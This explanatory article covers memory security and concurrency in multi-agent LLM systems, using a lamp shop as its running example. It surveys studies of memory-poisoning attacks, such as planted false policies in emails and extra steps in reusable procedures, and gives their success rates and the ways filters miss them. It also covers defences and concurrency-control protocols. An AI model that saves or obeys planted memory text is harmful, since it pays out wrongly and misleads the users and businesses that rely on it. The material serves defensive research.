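Limits on who can read memory don't stop an agent from changing what others rely on. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses three roles to control changes. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can load and query a workspace but not change it. In the shop, the manager could own the rules, the records agent could add order notes, and all three agents could read the rules but not edit them.

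In AIM's design, only the user who created a memory can update or delete it, even if it is public. But any user can add a new public memory, and nothing checks whether it is true. A permitted writer can also save text that an attacker planted, so a system needs content controls as well as write permissions.

Even a true item can do harm if it is applied outside its proper scope. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several users from shared knowledge, where information that is valid for one user can silently make another's result wrong. If the manager lets one loyal customer return a lamp after 20 days and the records agent saves this as a general rule, the shop will start paying late claims from everyone.

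### Provenance and deletion

A provenance record lists who wrote an item, when, and from which sources. In the MemClaw test, each chain described an invented incident in four steps, from an observation to the verification of a repair, and each item linked to the one before it. ArgusFleet traced every chain back to its start and identified the right writer at each step. It had to stay below the service's limit of ten writes per second because rejected writes had left chains incomplete in earlier runs. The test program supplied the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves provenance but does not show whether a real agent would name its sources correctly.

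Provenance also matters for deletion. If a customer asks the shop to delete her complaint, the shop has to find every summary and extracted fact that came from it. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the raw record wasn't enough. The methods that worked also dealt with derived items. Finding those items requires following the links forwards from source to summary, but ArgusFleet tested them only backwards.

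*GateMem* (2026) tested what agents reveal after a deletion request, as part of a benchmark with 2,218 questions set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. An agent failed if it revealed or confirmed the deleted information, or didn't give the expected "no memory" response. Agents using GPT-5.4 and ordinary retrieval failed 7.9% of the deletion questions in the medical setting and 32.8% in education. They often failed on yes-or-no questions about a deleted detail. The benchmark scores only the agent's answers, so an agent could pass while the data remained on disk.

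### What separation costs

GateMem also found that access control can make a system much less useful, but doesn't always. In the medical setting, adding information about the requester and the access policy to retrieval cut access violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In the office setting, violations fell from 29.8% to 19.9% and correct answers rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.0%. None of the methods tested was strong on usefulness, access control and deletion together.

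In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and a store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. When the store was shared, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When the store was private, both versions scored 0 of 50. Neither agent could complete the task without the other's half, so making memory private should harm most real work less. The experiment is also a warning, because the agents coordinated without being told that the store was shared or that other agents existed. The researchers recommend separating shared state, giving each part its own namespace and logging its use.

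An approach with fewer drawbacks is to share methods but not personal details. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents reuse experience from other users' tasks while taking preferences only from the current user's memory. This worked better than single-user memory with all four models they tried, and it helped most when the user had little relevant history. The shop's agents could likewise share the lesson that a photograph settles most disputes about cracked shades, while keeping each photograph with its customer's case.

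## Keeping planted instructions out of memory

Even with correct access rules, a permitted agent can save a false rule that it read in a stranger's email.

### How an email becomes a rule

Suppose a customer complains about a lamp that arrived 40 days ago, and the email mentions in passing that the shop accepts complaints about lamps for 60 days, though the real limit is 14. At the end of its session, the intake agent summarises what it has read and includes the 60-day limit as shop policy. The records agent saves that policy among the rules, without the customer's name or the original email. When the refund agent later searches for the time limit, it finds what looks like a rule and pays the refund.

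In memory poisoning, the attacker never accesses the memory store directly. The attack needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context window each time it takes effect.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to lasting memory:

| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | How the false limit could get in |
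|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | The email asks the agent to remember the limit |
| Standing policy in the developer's instructions | Any content that seems to fit the policy | The model's judgement | The agent has orders to save useful facts, and the limit looks like one |
| Compaction (condensing a long history) | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising instructions and the model | The limit survives in the session summary |
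| Experience turned into a procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | The agent saves a method for late lamp claims that includes the limit |

They trace these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of where a statement came from. Two are in the developer's prompts: vague policies about what to save, and instructions for summarising that treat trusted and untrusted text alike.

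The other five lie in the surrounding software. It puts all sources into one context window and usually saves memory entries without checking them. An outsider can trigger compaction by sending enough text to fill the window. Some agents save new procedures without inspecting them, and some later refine them, treating every step that ran without an error as sound. A planted step can then become more firmly established each time the agent uses it.

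The missing check before saving affects the first three channels in the table, so it is probably the best weakness to fix first.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones across seven kinds of work, such as email and web browsing. Each attack case places hostile text in material the agent handles during a task. After the session, a judge model checks whether the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in memory. The agent then receives a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent follows the planted instruction.

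The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In this table, the "followed" columns count only the cases in which the agent had saved the text:

| Attack | OpenClaw saved | OpenClaw followed | HERMES saved | HERMES followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
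| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | not supported | not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

About 5% of all attempts against OpenClaw and 43% of those against HERMES entered memory and affected a later session. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results.

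Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters and loads saved memory into every new session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

Comparing two agents that differ in several ways can't establish how much each difference contributes. But the explanation fits the row for plausible false facts. Those texts contain no command to obey, so the policy on what to save should matter most there, and the two agents' figures are far apart, at 8.3% and 64.5%.

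The study used one model and excluded memory stores shared by several users. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, so real systems could do better or worse.

### MemoryDojo

MPBench checks a single later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows one planted text through sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, with five memory systems. The benchmark has 155 such sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more.

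The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Luna in every setting. They also had a second model refine the attack text for each memory system, using separate practice tasks. These are the results for Luna when all the tasks in a sequence came from one domain:

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain attack | Later tasks affected, refined attack | Runs affected at least once, plain | Runs affected at least once, refined | Normal tasks completed, plain | Normal tasks completed, refined |
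|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 60.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% | 69.5% | 53.7% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Four of the systems stored the plain attack in at least 97% of runs. The exception, Mem0, uses a model to extract facts from each session and stored the attack in 61%. The systems differed more at retrieval. A-MEM returned the planted text in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti returned it in 33%. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns only the relations it has extracted. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the planted text was in the store word for word but absent from the search results.

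Models didn't always follow the planted text they retrieved, and how often they did varied widely. With Letta and the refined attack, Luna had the text in its context in 72% of later tasks and followed it in 46%. GLM-5.3-Flash had it in every later task but followed it in 15%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed different patterns again, so a team should test the combination of model and memory that it runs.

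Planted instructions usually had less effect as time passed and other memories accumulated. In sequences that mixed domains, the effect faded over dozens of sessions in four of the systems. In Letta, the attack kept succeeding in about 15% of later tasks, probably because Letta always keeps a core block of memory in the context. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack succeeded in no more than 5.3% of later tasks on any system, and in none on Letta. Even then, it succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora's runs, and one success could be enough to cause harm if the agent makes payments.

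The effect on normal work was uneven. Under the refined attack, agents completed fewer tasks with A-MEM and Letta but more with Memora. In the runs with earlier conversations, Yang and colleagues report that task success largely held up, while recall of harmless conversations got worse with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. An organization that monitored only task completion could easily miss the attack.

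Agents also saved records of having followed the planted text, and later searches returned these as well. Deleting the original entry therefore isn't enough.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

Much of this research responds to two earlier attacks. One is AgentPoison (2024), which plants examples in an agent's memory store so that a trigger phrase retrieves them. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports an end-to-end success rate of about 62% for this attack. Dash and colleagues object that the attack assumes direct access to the store.

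MINJA (2025) works without that access. An ordinary user sends a series of queries that lead the agent itself to save a false association. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original study, the attack got its text stored more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) treats MINJA as unrealistic too, because the attacker has to talk to the agent. That objection is fair for a personal assistant that answers only to its owner, but much weaker for the shop, where anyone can email the intake agent.

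Their own attack, GhostWriter, uses only emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory agents and four models, it got its text saved about 98% of the time and changed later behaviour about 60% of the time. The 98% is partly due to agents that save nearly everything they receive. OpenClaw's 34.3% in MPBench shows that not every agent does this.

Sunil and colleagues also questioned the assumption that the memory starts out empty. They repeated MINJA on a health records agent running GPT-4o-mini, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory. With six genuine records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.7%. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three.

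The experiment used only one pair of patients, but its result matches MemoryDojo's finding that genuine entries crowd out planted ones. An attacker can therefore choose a subject with few genuine entries. For example, the shop may have thousands of notes about lamps but only one rule about the time limit.

### Why prompt-injection filters miss these attacks

Most prompt-injection filters look for text that gives the model orders. A false refund policy gives none.

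Dash and colleagues tried four such filters on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with explicit signals, such as commands, but only 42.5% of the others. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini and found a wider gap, with 85% of their demanding messages detected but only 6% of the politely worded ones.

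*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis's filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements, which all reused the wording of questions the agent would later face. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the stored entries, yet the agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

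Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of this kind wouldn't help, because nothing in the text itself shows that it is false. This seems right, because a filter could reject the 60-day limit only by checking it against the real one, which is 14 days.

### Stricter checks before saving

A check can do better if it also considers where the text came from and what harm it could do. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry. In its strictest version, a model scores each proposed entry on seven points, including its source, possible harm and conflicts with existing memories. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision, and a second model looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first.

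This version admitted an average of 15% of planted texts under three of the four models, but 77% under the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The defence only slightly reduced answer quality in the A-MEM agent, where scores for how closely answers matched the reference fell by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and could word their texts to pass its checklist.

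*MemSentry* (2026) takes a simpler approach and quarantines everything from an unverified outside source, whatever it contains. This stops outside attacks by design, but it would also hold back every customer's report of a cracked shade until someone released it.

*MemPoison* (2026) points out that no check before saving can determine which entries the agent will later read together. One note might say that the manager can extend the deadline for damaged lamps, and another that the manager has done so for order 5514. Each looks harmless alone, but together they could justify a refund.

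### Keeping the source and approving lasting rules

A provenance record would show that the 60-day limit came from a customer, but only if the summary keeps it. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), filtering by source failed after summarising because the summary had already lost the source. Ordinary software should therefore attach the source before the model summarises anything, and copy it to every result.

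In the shop, the 60-day note would be labeled as coming from a customer's email about one order. It could stay in that order's file, where it is an accurate record of what the customer wrote. If the records agent tried to save it as a rule, the software would hold it for the manager, who would see the original email beside it and reject it. When the refund agent next looked up the time limit, its software would search only the approved rules and find 14 days.

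The refund agent might still find the 60-day claim in the order file. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* found that readable labels alone didn't stop agents from acting on planted text, so the shop also needs a check at payment. The payments software could compare the delivery date with the approved limit and refuse a refund requested 40 days after delivery. The same paper found that a check on actions without reliable provenance stopped attacks but also blocked legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

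The label must also carry over to anything an agent concludes from the note. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a retrieval filter prevented all unsafe actions until the agent began saving its own decisions. The saved decision remained active in 22 runs, and in 19 of those the next agent acted unsafely despite the filter. If the refund agent paid a late claim and saved the 60-day limit as its reason, that entry would need the customer's label too.

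*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes giving untrusted information more authority only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user gives fresh approval for the specific action. Two copies of the same web page don't count as two parties. For the shop, neither a second email from the same customer nor the intake agent's summary of the first should count as independent confirmation.

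Requiring the manager to approve rules is practical because rules seldom change. Approving every customer note would take far more work, and the manager would probably approve some carelessly.

### Trust scores

A system can also score each memory entry by how far it should be trusted. Sunil and colleagues combined several checks into a score from 0 to 1 and tested it with two models against 101 attack queries. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned, and a later filter that removed entries scoring below 0.5 would have kept them all.

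In the second case, the score mostly reflected how confident the model was. A well-written false policy can easily earn high confidence.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the agents that write entries instead. In his tests, trust is the mean of a beta distribution:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Here *α* grows with evidence of good behaviour and *β* with evidence of bad behaviour. Each agent starts with a score of 2/3, and the system blocks agents that score below 0.3 from writing. In simulations of 200 operations, an agent that poisoned memory from the start ended at 0.048. One that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned hostile fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

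Both hostile agents ended below the limit, but one planted refund rule could do damage long before that. The method would also work poorly for the shop because the intake agent isn't hostile and writes mostly accurate notes, so its score might never fall far enough. If it did, the shop would lose all its notes from customers' emails.

### Checks at retrieval

Instead of blocking entries, a system can rank untrusted ones lower when an agent searches. Aegis adds a weighted trust value to the similarity score, with 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the agent's own conversations. Leaving out the minor terms:

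score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

An untrusted entry outranks one from the agent's own conversations when its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ, where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by resembling the expected questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

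With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered from 30.0% to 47.5%. But this setting excluded almost all untrusted entries. When Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as untrusted, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% even without an attack.

He suggests limiting the share of the context that untrusted entries can fill, though he hasn't built this. The shop has an easier option because it knows which source it needs for each kind of information. It can let customers report what is wrong with a lamp but accept only the manager's word on how long they have to complain.

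A model can also judge each retrieved entry. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested this and three other simple defences without any attacks, using 255 questions about five long conversations. None of the four measurably reduced accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Together they increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 4.5%.

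The check at retrieval nevertheless withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. Reviewers found good grounds for only 2 of 50 sampled removals, and 26 of the 50 took out something relevant. Bhowmik suggests showing the checking model the question and the original source, but didn't test this.

### What SMSR certifies

Sharma's Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR) is meant to provide a defence with a mathematical guarantee. In its first part, a server uses a secret key to sign each new entry with a code, and the software ignores entries without a valid code. If the key stays secret and only the server can sign entries, someone who can write to the database has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ probability of forging a code.

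The signature does not stop the planted refund policy. The records agent saves the 60-day note in the normal way, so the server signs it.

The second part deals with signed entries that are hostile. The software retrieves *m* entries, draws *k* of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this *n* times with fresh draws. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label. If *t* of the *m* entries are hostile, the probability that a draw contains none of them is

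*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For an odd number of draws, the probability that most draws contain a hostile entry is

*δ* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)ⁱ *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Under Sharma's theorem, the probability of a malicious answer is at most *δ*. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which every draw that includes a hostile entry produces a malicious answer.

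Suppose the software retrieves 20 entries about lamp refunds, including the 60-day note, and makes five draws of five entries each from them. Each draw has a 25% chance of including the note, so *δ* is 10.4%. *δ* rises to 40.2% with two planted notes and 68.4% with three.

The certificate covers one answer at a time. The planted note stays in memory, and the software makes new draws for every claim. In the worst case, an attacker who sends ten late claims has about a two in three chance of getting at least one refund. Random draws can also leave out the real rule. If only one of the 20 entries gives the 14-day limit, three-quarters of the draws will miss it.

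The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge labels a malicious answer correct, the software may return that answer even when most draws were clean. To judge answers about a private refund policy, the judge would need access to the real policy, and a system with that access could apply the policy directly.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority to win, but the software chooses the most common of three labels. With seven draws, three malicious answers could beat two correct ones and two that were neither. With five draws, malicious answers without a majority can at most tie.

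In 450 trials with one planted entry among about 20, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against SMSR, compared with 93% to 100% without its second part. When the attacker instead used ordinary queries to get the agent to write the malicious entry itself, success fell from 65.3% to 5.3%. A competing method with no certificate, modelled on A-MemGuard, did about as well as SMSR in the first test, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding.

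The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran only 80 such trials across four configurations, so the difference may be a single question. The full defence needs ten model calls per question instead of one. He leaves to future work systems, such as the shop, in which one agent writes to another's memory.

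## Keeping shared state current when agents work at the same time

A rule can be genuine, approved and accessible to the right agents but still be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. When several agents work at once, this can happen without an attacker or a model error.

### Stale reads, lost updates and conflicting writes

A read is stale if it returns an outdated value, or if the value changes before the agent uses it to make a decision. For example, the refund agent might read the 30-day rule a minute before the manager replaces it with the 14-day rule, then approve a claim under the old rule.

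A lost update occurs when two agents read the same version of an item, change different parts of it, and each save the whole item. The second save erases the first agent's change. For example, if one run of the records agent adds a courier report to an order note while another corrects the delivery date, the change saved first is lost.

Writes conflict when their results don't make sense together, even if the agents wrote to different items. For example, one run might refund a lamp while another, working from the customer's second email, orders a replacement.

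None of these failures produces an error message. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are of this kind. As evidence, they cite a study that attributed 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents. That category covers much more than stale or conflicting data, so the share caused by such data is probably much lower. But they are right that database researchers named these problems and found remedies for them decades ago.

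### Two refunds from one balance

Order 6031 cost $100, and its record in the shared store is at version 7, with a refundable balance of $100. The customer has sent two emails about the order, and a separate run of the refund agent handles each one. Each run reads the balance, approves an $80 refund and calculates a new balance of $20.

| Control | First run | Second run | Total paid | Final balance |
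|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads $100, writes $20, pays $80 | Reads $100, writes $20, pays $80 | $160 | $20 |
| Locking | Locks the balance, reads $100, writes $20, pays $80, unlocks | Waits, reads $20, refuses | $80 | $20 |
| Version check | Reads $100 at version 7; the store accepts $20 as version 8; pays $80 | Reads $100 at version 7; the store rejects its write because the balance is now at version 8; reads $20, refuses | $80 | $20 |

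Without concurrency control, the shop pays $60 more than the order cost. The final balance is $20 in every row, so someone who checked only the stored balance wouldn't notice the overpayment.

Locking makes the second run wait. The version check, also called optimistic concurrency control, lets both runs work and checks at the end whether anything has changed. It prevents the overpayment only if each run gets its new balance accepted before it pays. If both runs paid first, the store would reject the second write after the second $80 had been sent. If a run pays last, a crash could leave the customer unpaid, but that is easier to correct than an overpayment.

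For a single number, the agents don't need to handle locks or versions. The payments software can use one database command that subtracts $80 only if at least $80 remains. The command takes milliseconds, and no model runs in the meantime. But it protects only the balance. The agent also relied on the time limit, the courier's report and nobody having ordered a replacement, and any of these could have changed while the agent was working.

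### Why agents strain the database remedies

A database can protect a whole decision by treating its reads and writes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The usual standard for concurrent transactions is serializability, which guarantees the same result as running them one at a time in some order.

Both locking and version checks can provide this, but they work best when transactions are short. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, while a model can reason for minutes. In the $80 lamp case, the refund agent waited six minutes for the courier, and a lock on the order would have blocked every other agent during that time. A lock that expired after one minute would have let a second run start while the first was still working.

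A version check avoids the waiting but can waste a lot of work. A database can repeat a rejected transaction with little computation, but an agent has to repeat its model calls. A model doesn't always give the same output for the same input, so the second attempt might refuse a claim that the first approved. If the first attempt has already sent the customer an email, restarting can't undo that.

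Some control over concurrent work is still useful. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a coding system in which agents work on separate copies of the code and merge them after checks. CAID scored 63.3%, while agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

### CoAgent

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, gave two agents separate tasks on a live cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later takes a small share of live traffic, for one of the three services, called `geo`. The failure took about eight seconds:

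1. Agent A listed the services and found the three bad ones.
2. At 4.5 seconds, agent B looked up the version that `geo` was running, which was still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, agent B created the canary with that version.
4. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. Nothing would visibly go wrong until the next release sent customers to the canary.

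If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found four bad services. Neither order gives the actual result, so the run wasn't serializable. Giving each agent its own services to change wouldn't have helped, because they never changed the same service.

Lyu and colleagues identify two gaps in the database remedies. One is performance, which suffers from long locks and repeated work. Agents make this worse by reading far more than they need, such as a list of every service, which creates more conflicts.

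The functionality gap concerns holding changes back or undoing them. A version check works only if an agent's changes can stay private until the system accepts them, but on a live cluster an agent has to make a change to see what it does. Locking has a similar problem when two agents deadlock, each waiting for a lock the other holds. The system then has to cancel one agent's work, which has already changed the cluster.

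CoAgent's protocol, MTPO, leaves part of the repair to the model:

1. The framework puts the agents in a fixed order before they start. In the canary case, A comes before B.
2. Agents act only through registered tools. Each tool declares what it reads and writes, and first saves whatever it needs to reverse its own effect.
3. A read returns the value that reflects the writes so far of the agent itself and those before it in the order, even if a later agent has already changed it.
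4. Writes take effect immediately. If one arrives out of order, the framework reverses later agents' writes where necessary and reapplies everything in the right order.
5. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the framework adds a notice to the later agent's context window. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
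6. A tool that can't reverse its effect, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order prevents endless corrections. For example, one agent might have to set *x* to half of *y* while another has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each had to react to the other's changes, they would keep halving the values forever. Under MTPO, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the second agent adjusts its value and stops.

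In the canary case, B received a notice of A's repair, checked the version again and corrected the canary with one command. B finished 6.4 seconds after A's change, compared with about 29 seconds when starting over under a version check.

| Method | Average speed on ten workloads (one at a time = 1) | Time in the canary case | Canary correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
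| No control | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Version check | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| MTPO | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

The researchers built each workload from two tasks that were bound to conflict, and ran it ten times with each method. Without concurrency control, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The version check caused an average of 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, while MTPO used 1.15 times as many. A version check should do much better in systems where agents seldom conflict, because it would rarely have to repeat work.

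In 5 of MTPO's 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues prove that MTPO is serializable, but the proof assumes that agents always judge this correctly and that tools declare everything they access. The trials used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one may well make fewer mistakes. Still, one error in 20 is far too many for payments. The notices could also become a new route for prompt injection, because they put values that one agent wrote directly into another agent's context window.

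The second step is also demanding, because many such agents normally work through a general command line. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that builds tools on request and can inspect the system but not change it. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster-management tasks. Agents using these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents using an ordinary command line.

### S-Bus

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) takes a more conventional approach, using a server that holds the agents' shared items and applies a version check to every change. Its main addition is that the server automatically determines what each agent has read.

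Khan defines a structural race as occurring when two agents read the same item at version *v* and both commit a change to version *v* without rereading it after the first commit. The two $80 refunds fit this definition. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the result makes sense. An earlier draft included that criterion, and reviewers objected that there was no agreed way to judge it.

The check works as follows:

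1. Whenever an agent fetches an item, the server records the item's name and version in that agent's DeliveryLog.
2. When the agent submits a change, the server locks the store. The lock lasts only for the check and the save, not for the model's reasoning.
3. The server rejects the change if any other item in the agent's log now has a different version.
4. It also rejects the change if the item itself no longer has the version the agent expected.
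5. Otherwise it saves the change and raises the version number by one.

The third step could catch the refund and the replacement if both runs had fetched both fields. Once the refund was in the store, the other run's log would contain an old version of the refund field, so the server would reject the replacement.

However, the log contains only what agents fetch, and agents often reuse information from earlier in a conversation. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of references to stored items matched a fetch in the same step. With earlier fetches included, the log covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

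Those statements were often wrong. In a sample of 400 cases, a model acting as judge rated 32% of the items agents claimed to have used as not really used, and a human reviewer put the figure at 49%. An agent may also make the opposite and more dangerous error of relying on something it neither fetched nor mentioned, which the 99.8% figure doesn't measure. In the shop, the refund agent never fetched the email but relies on it by using the intake agent's account of it.

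Khan checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. TLC found no violation in 20.8 million states with three agents and three items. A separate computer-checked proof covers any number of agents, given one basic assumption about functions. Together, the check and the proof establish that the algorithm never accepts a change while another item in the agent's log is out of date. They don't cover reads missing from the log, or the server code, which Khan tested but did not prove correct.

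They also assume that agents don't submit false version numbers. An attacker who controls an agent could do that, so S-Bus protects mainly against accidents. Khan plans to have agents sign their requests, which would stop outsiders from forging them, but a compromised agent could still sign a false one.

In one experiment, four agents designed parts of a data pipeline that depended on each other. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted changes (92%) relied on an outdated version of another part. With it on, none of 638 did, as the rule guarantees, and the agents recovered from rejections by reading again and retrying. This is good evidence that the check works, but the 92% mostly reflects how often the experiment made agents write at the same time, so it may not apply to other systems.

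PostgreSQL and Redis also let no stale changes through when set up to make the same check. A team that already uses either database can therefore get the same protection without S-Bus, but has to track what its agents read.

Retries can fail repeatedly when many agents try to change the same item. With 16 agents changing one item, 85.6% of attempts conflicted. If each attempt independently had that chance of conflict, an agent allowed five attempts would fail all of them about 46% of the time.

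### When the fact is current but the plan is not

Both systems can miss an outdated fact that another agent's conclusion relies on. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give the example of a planner that reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and saves a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. Both items are the newest in the store, so they pass an ordinary freshness check.

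Chen and colleagues distinguish three versions of each input *x* that an action depends on:

- *F*(*x*), the version from which the planner made the plan
- *C*(*x*), the version that the acting agent holds
- *H*(*x*), the version that the input's owner has now

The agent's memory is current if *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input. The plan has "derivation currency" if *F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input. In the shipping example, *C* and *H* are both 4 but *F* is 3, so the plan lacks derivation currency.

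Their system, PlanFence, allows an action only if all three match. It requires developers to store each plan with links to the exact versions behind it, and to declare which inputs matter for each protected action. Before such an action, it does the following:

1. It starts from the plan and follows the links back until every branch reaches a declared input. It blocks the action if a record is missing or if two branches lead to different versions of the same input.
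2. It asks the owner of each input for the current version.
3. It fetches any input that has changed since the acting agent read it.
4. If the three versions differ for any input, it asks for a new plan based on the current inputs.
5. It checks the new plan in the same way. If anything differs again, it blocks the action.

The researchers tested whether S-Bus could catch such plans. When one agent both planned and acted, S-Bus caught all 30 outdated plans. When a second agent took over the plan, S-Bus caught none, because that agent had never fetched the old requirement and so the requirement wasn't in its log. Once the researchers supplied the versions each plan was based on, S-Bus caught all 30. PlanFence caught 29, and the remaining trial failed while starting up.

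In a further test with live models, five agents handled 30 tasks in which a requirement changed after planning. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. A version that checked only whether memory was fresh failed all 30, but the comparison is rather unfair because this version refreshed its memory after the agent had chosen an action. A better control gave the acting agent fresh inputs before it chose. That agent then chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks, but a later agent still had the old requirement and took a wrong corrective step, so refreshing only the acting agent also completed no tasks.

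Even without a check, agents sometimes act correctly when a plan is based on an outdated requirement. In 30 earlier runs with no check, 28 plans were based on the old requirement. The acting agent had the new requirement in 25 of those 28 cases, and of those 25, it acted correctly in 10 and wrongly in 15. Chen and colleagues chose this measure after looking at the runs, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those from the planned tests.

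The check takes little time compared with a model call. In replayed tasks over a simulated mobile network, PlanFence added 143 to 237 milliseconds per action, regardless of how often inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent added 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Announcements added less delay than PlanFence up to about one change per action.

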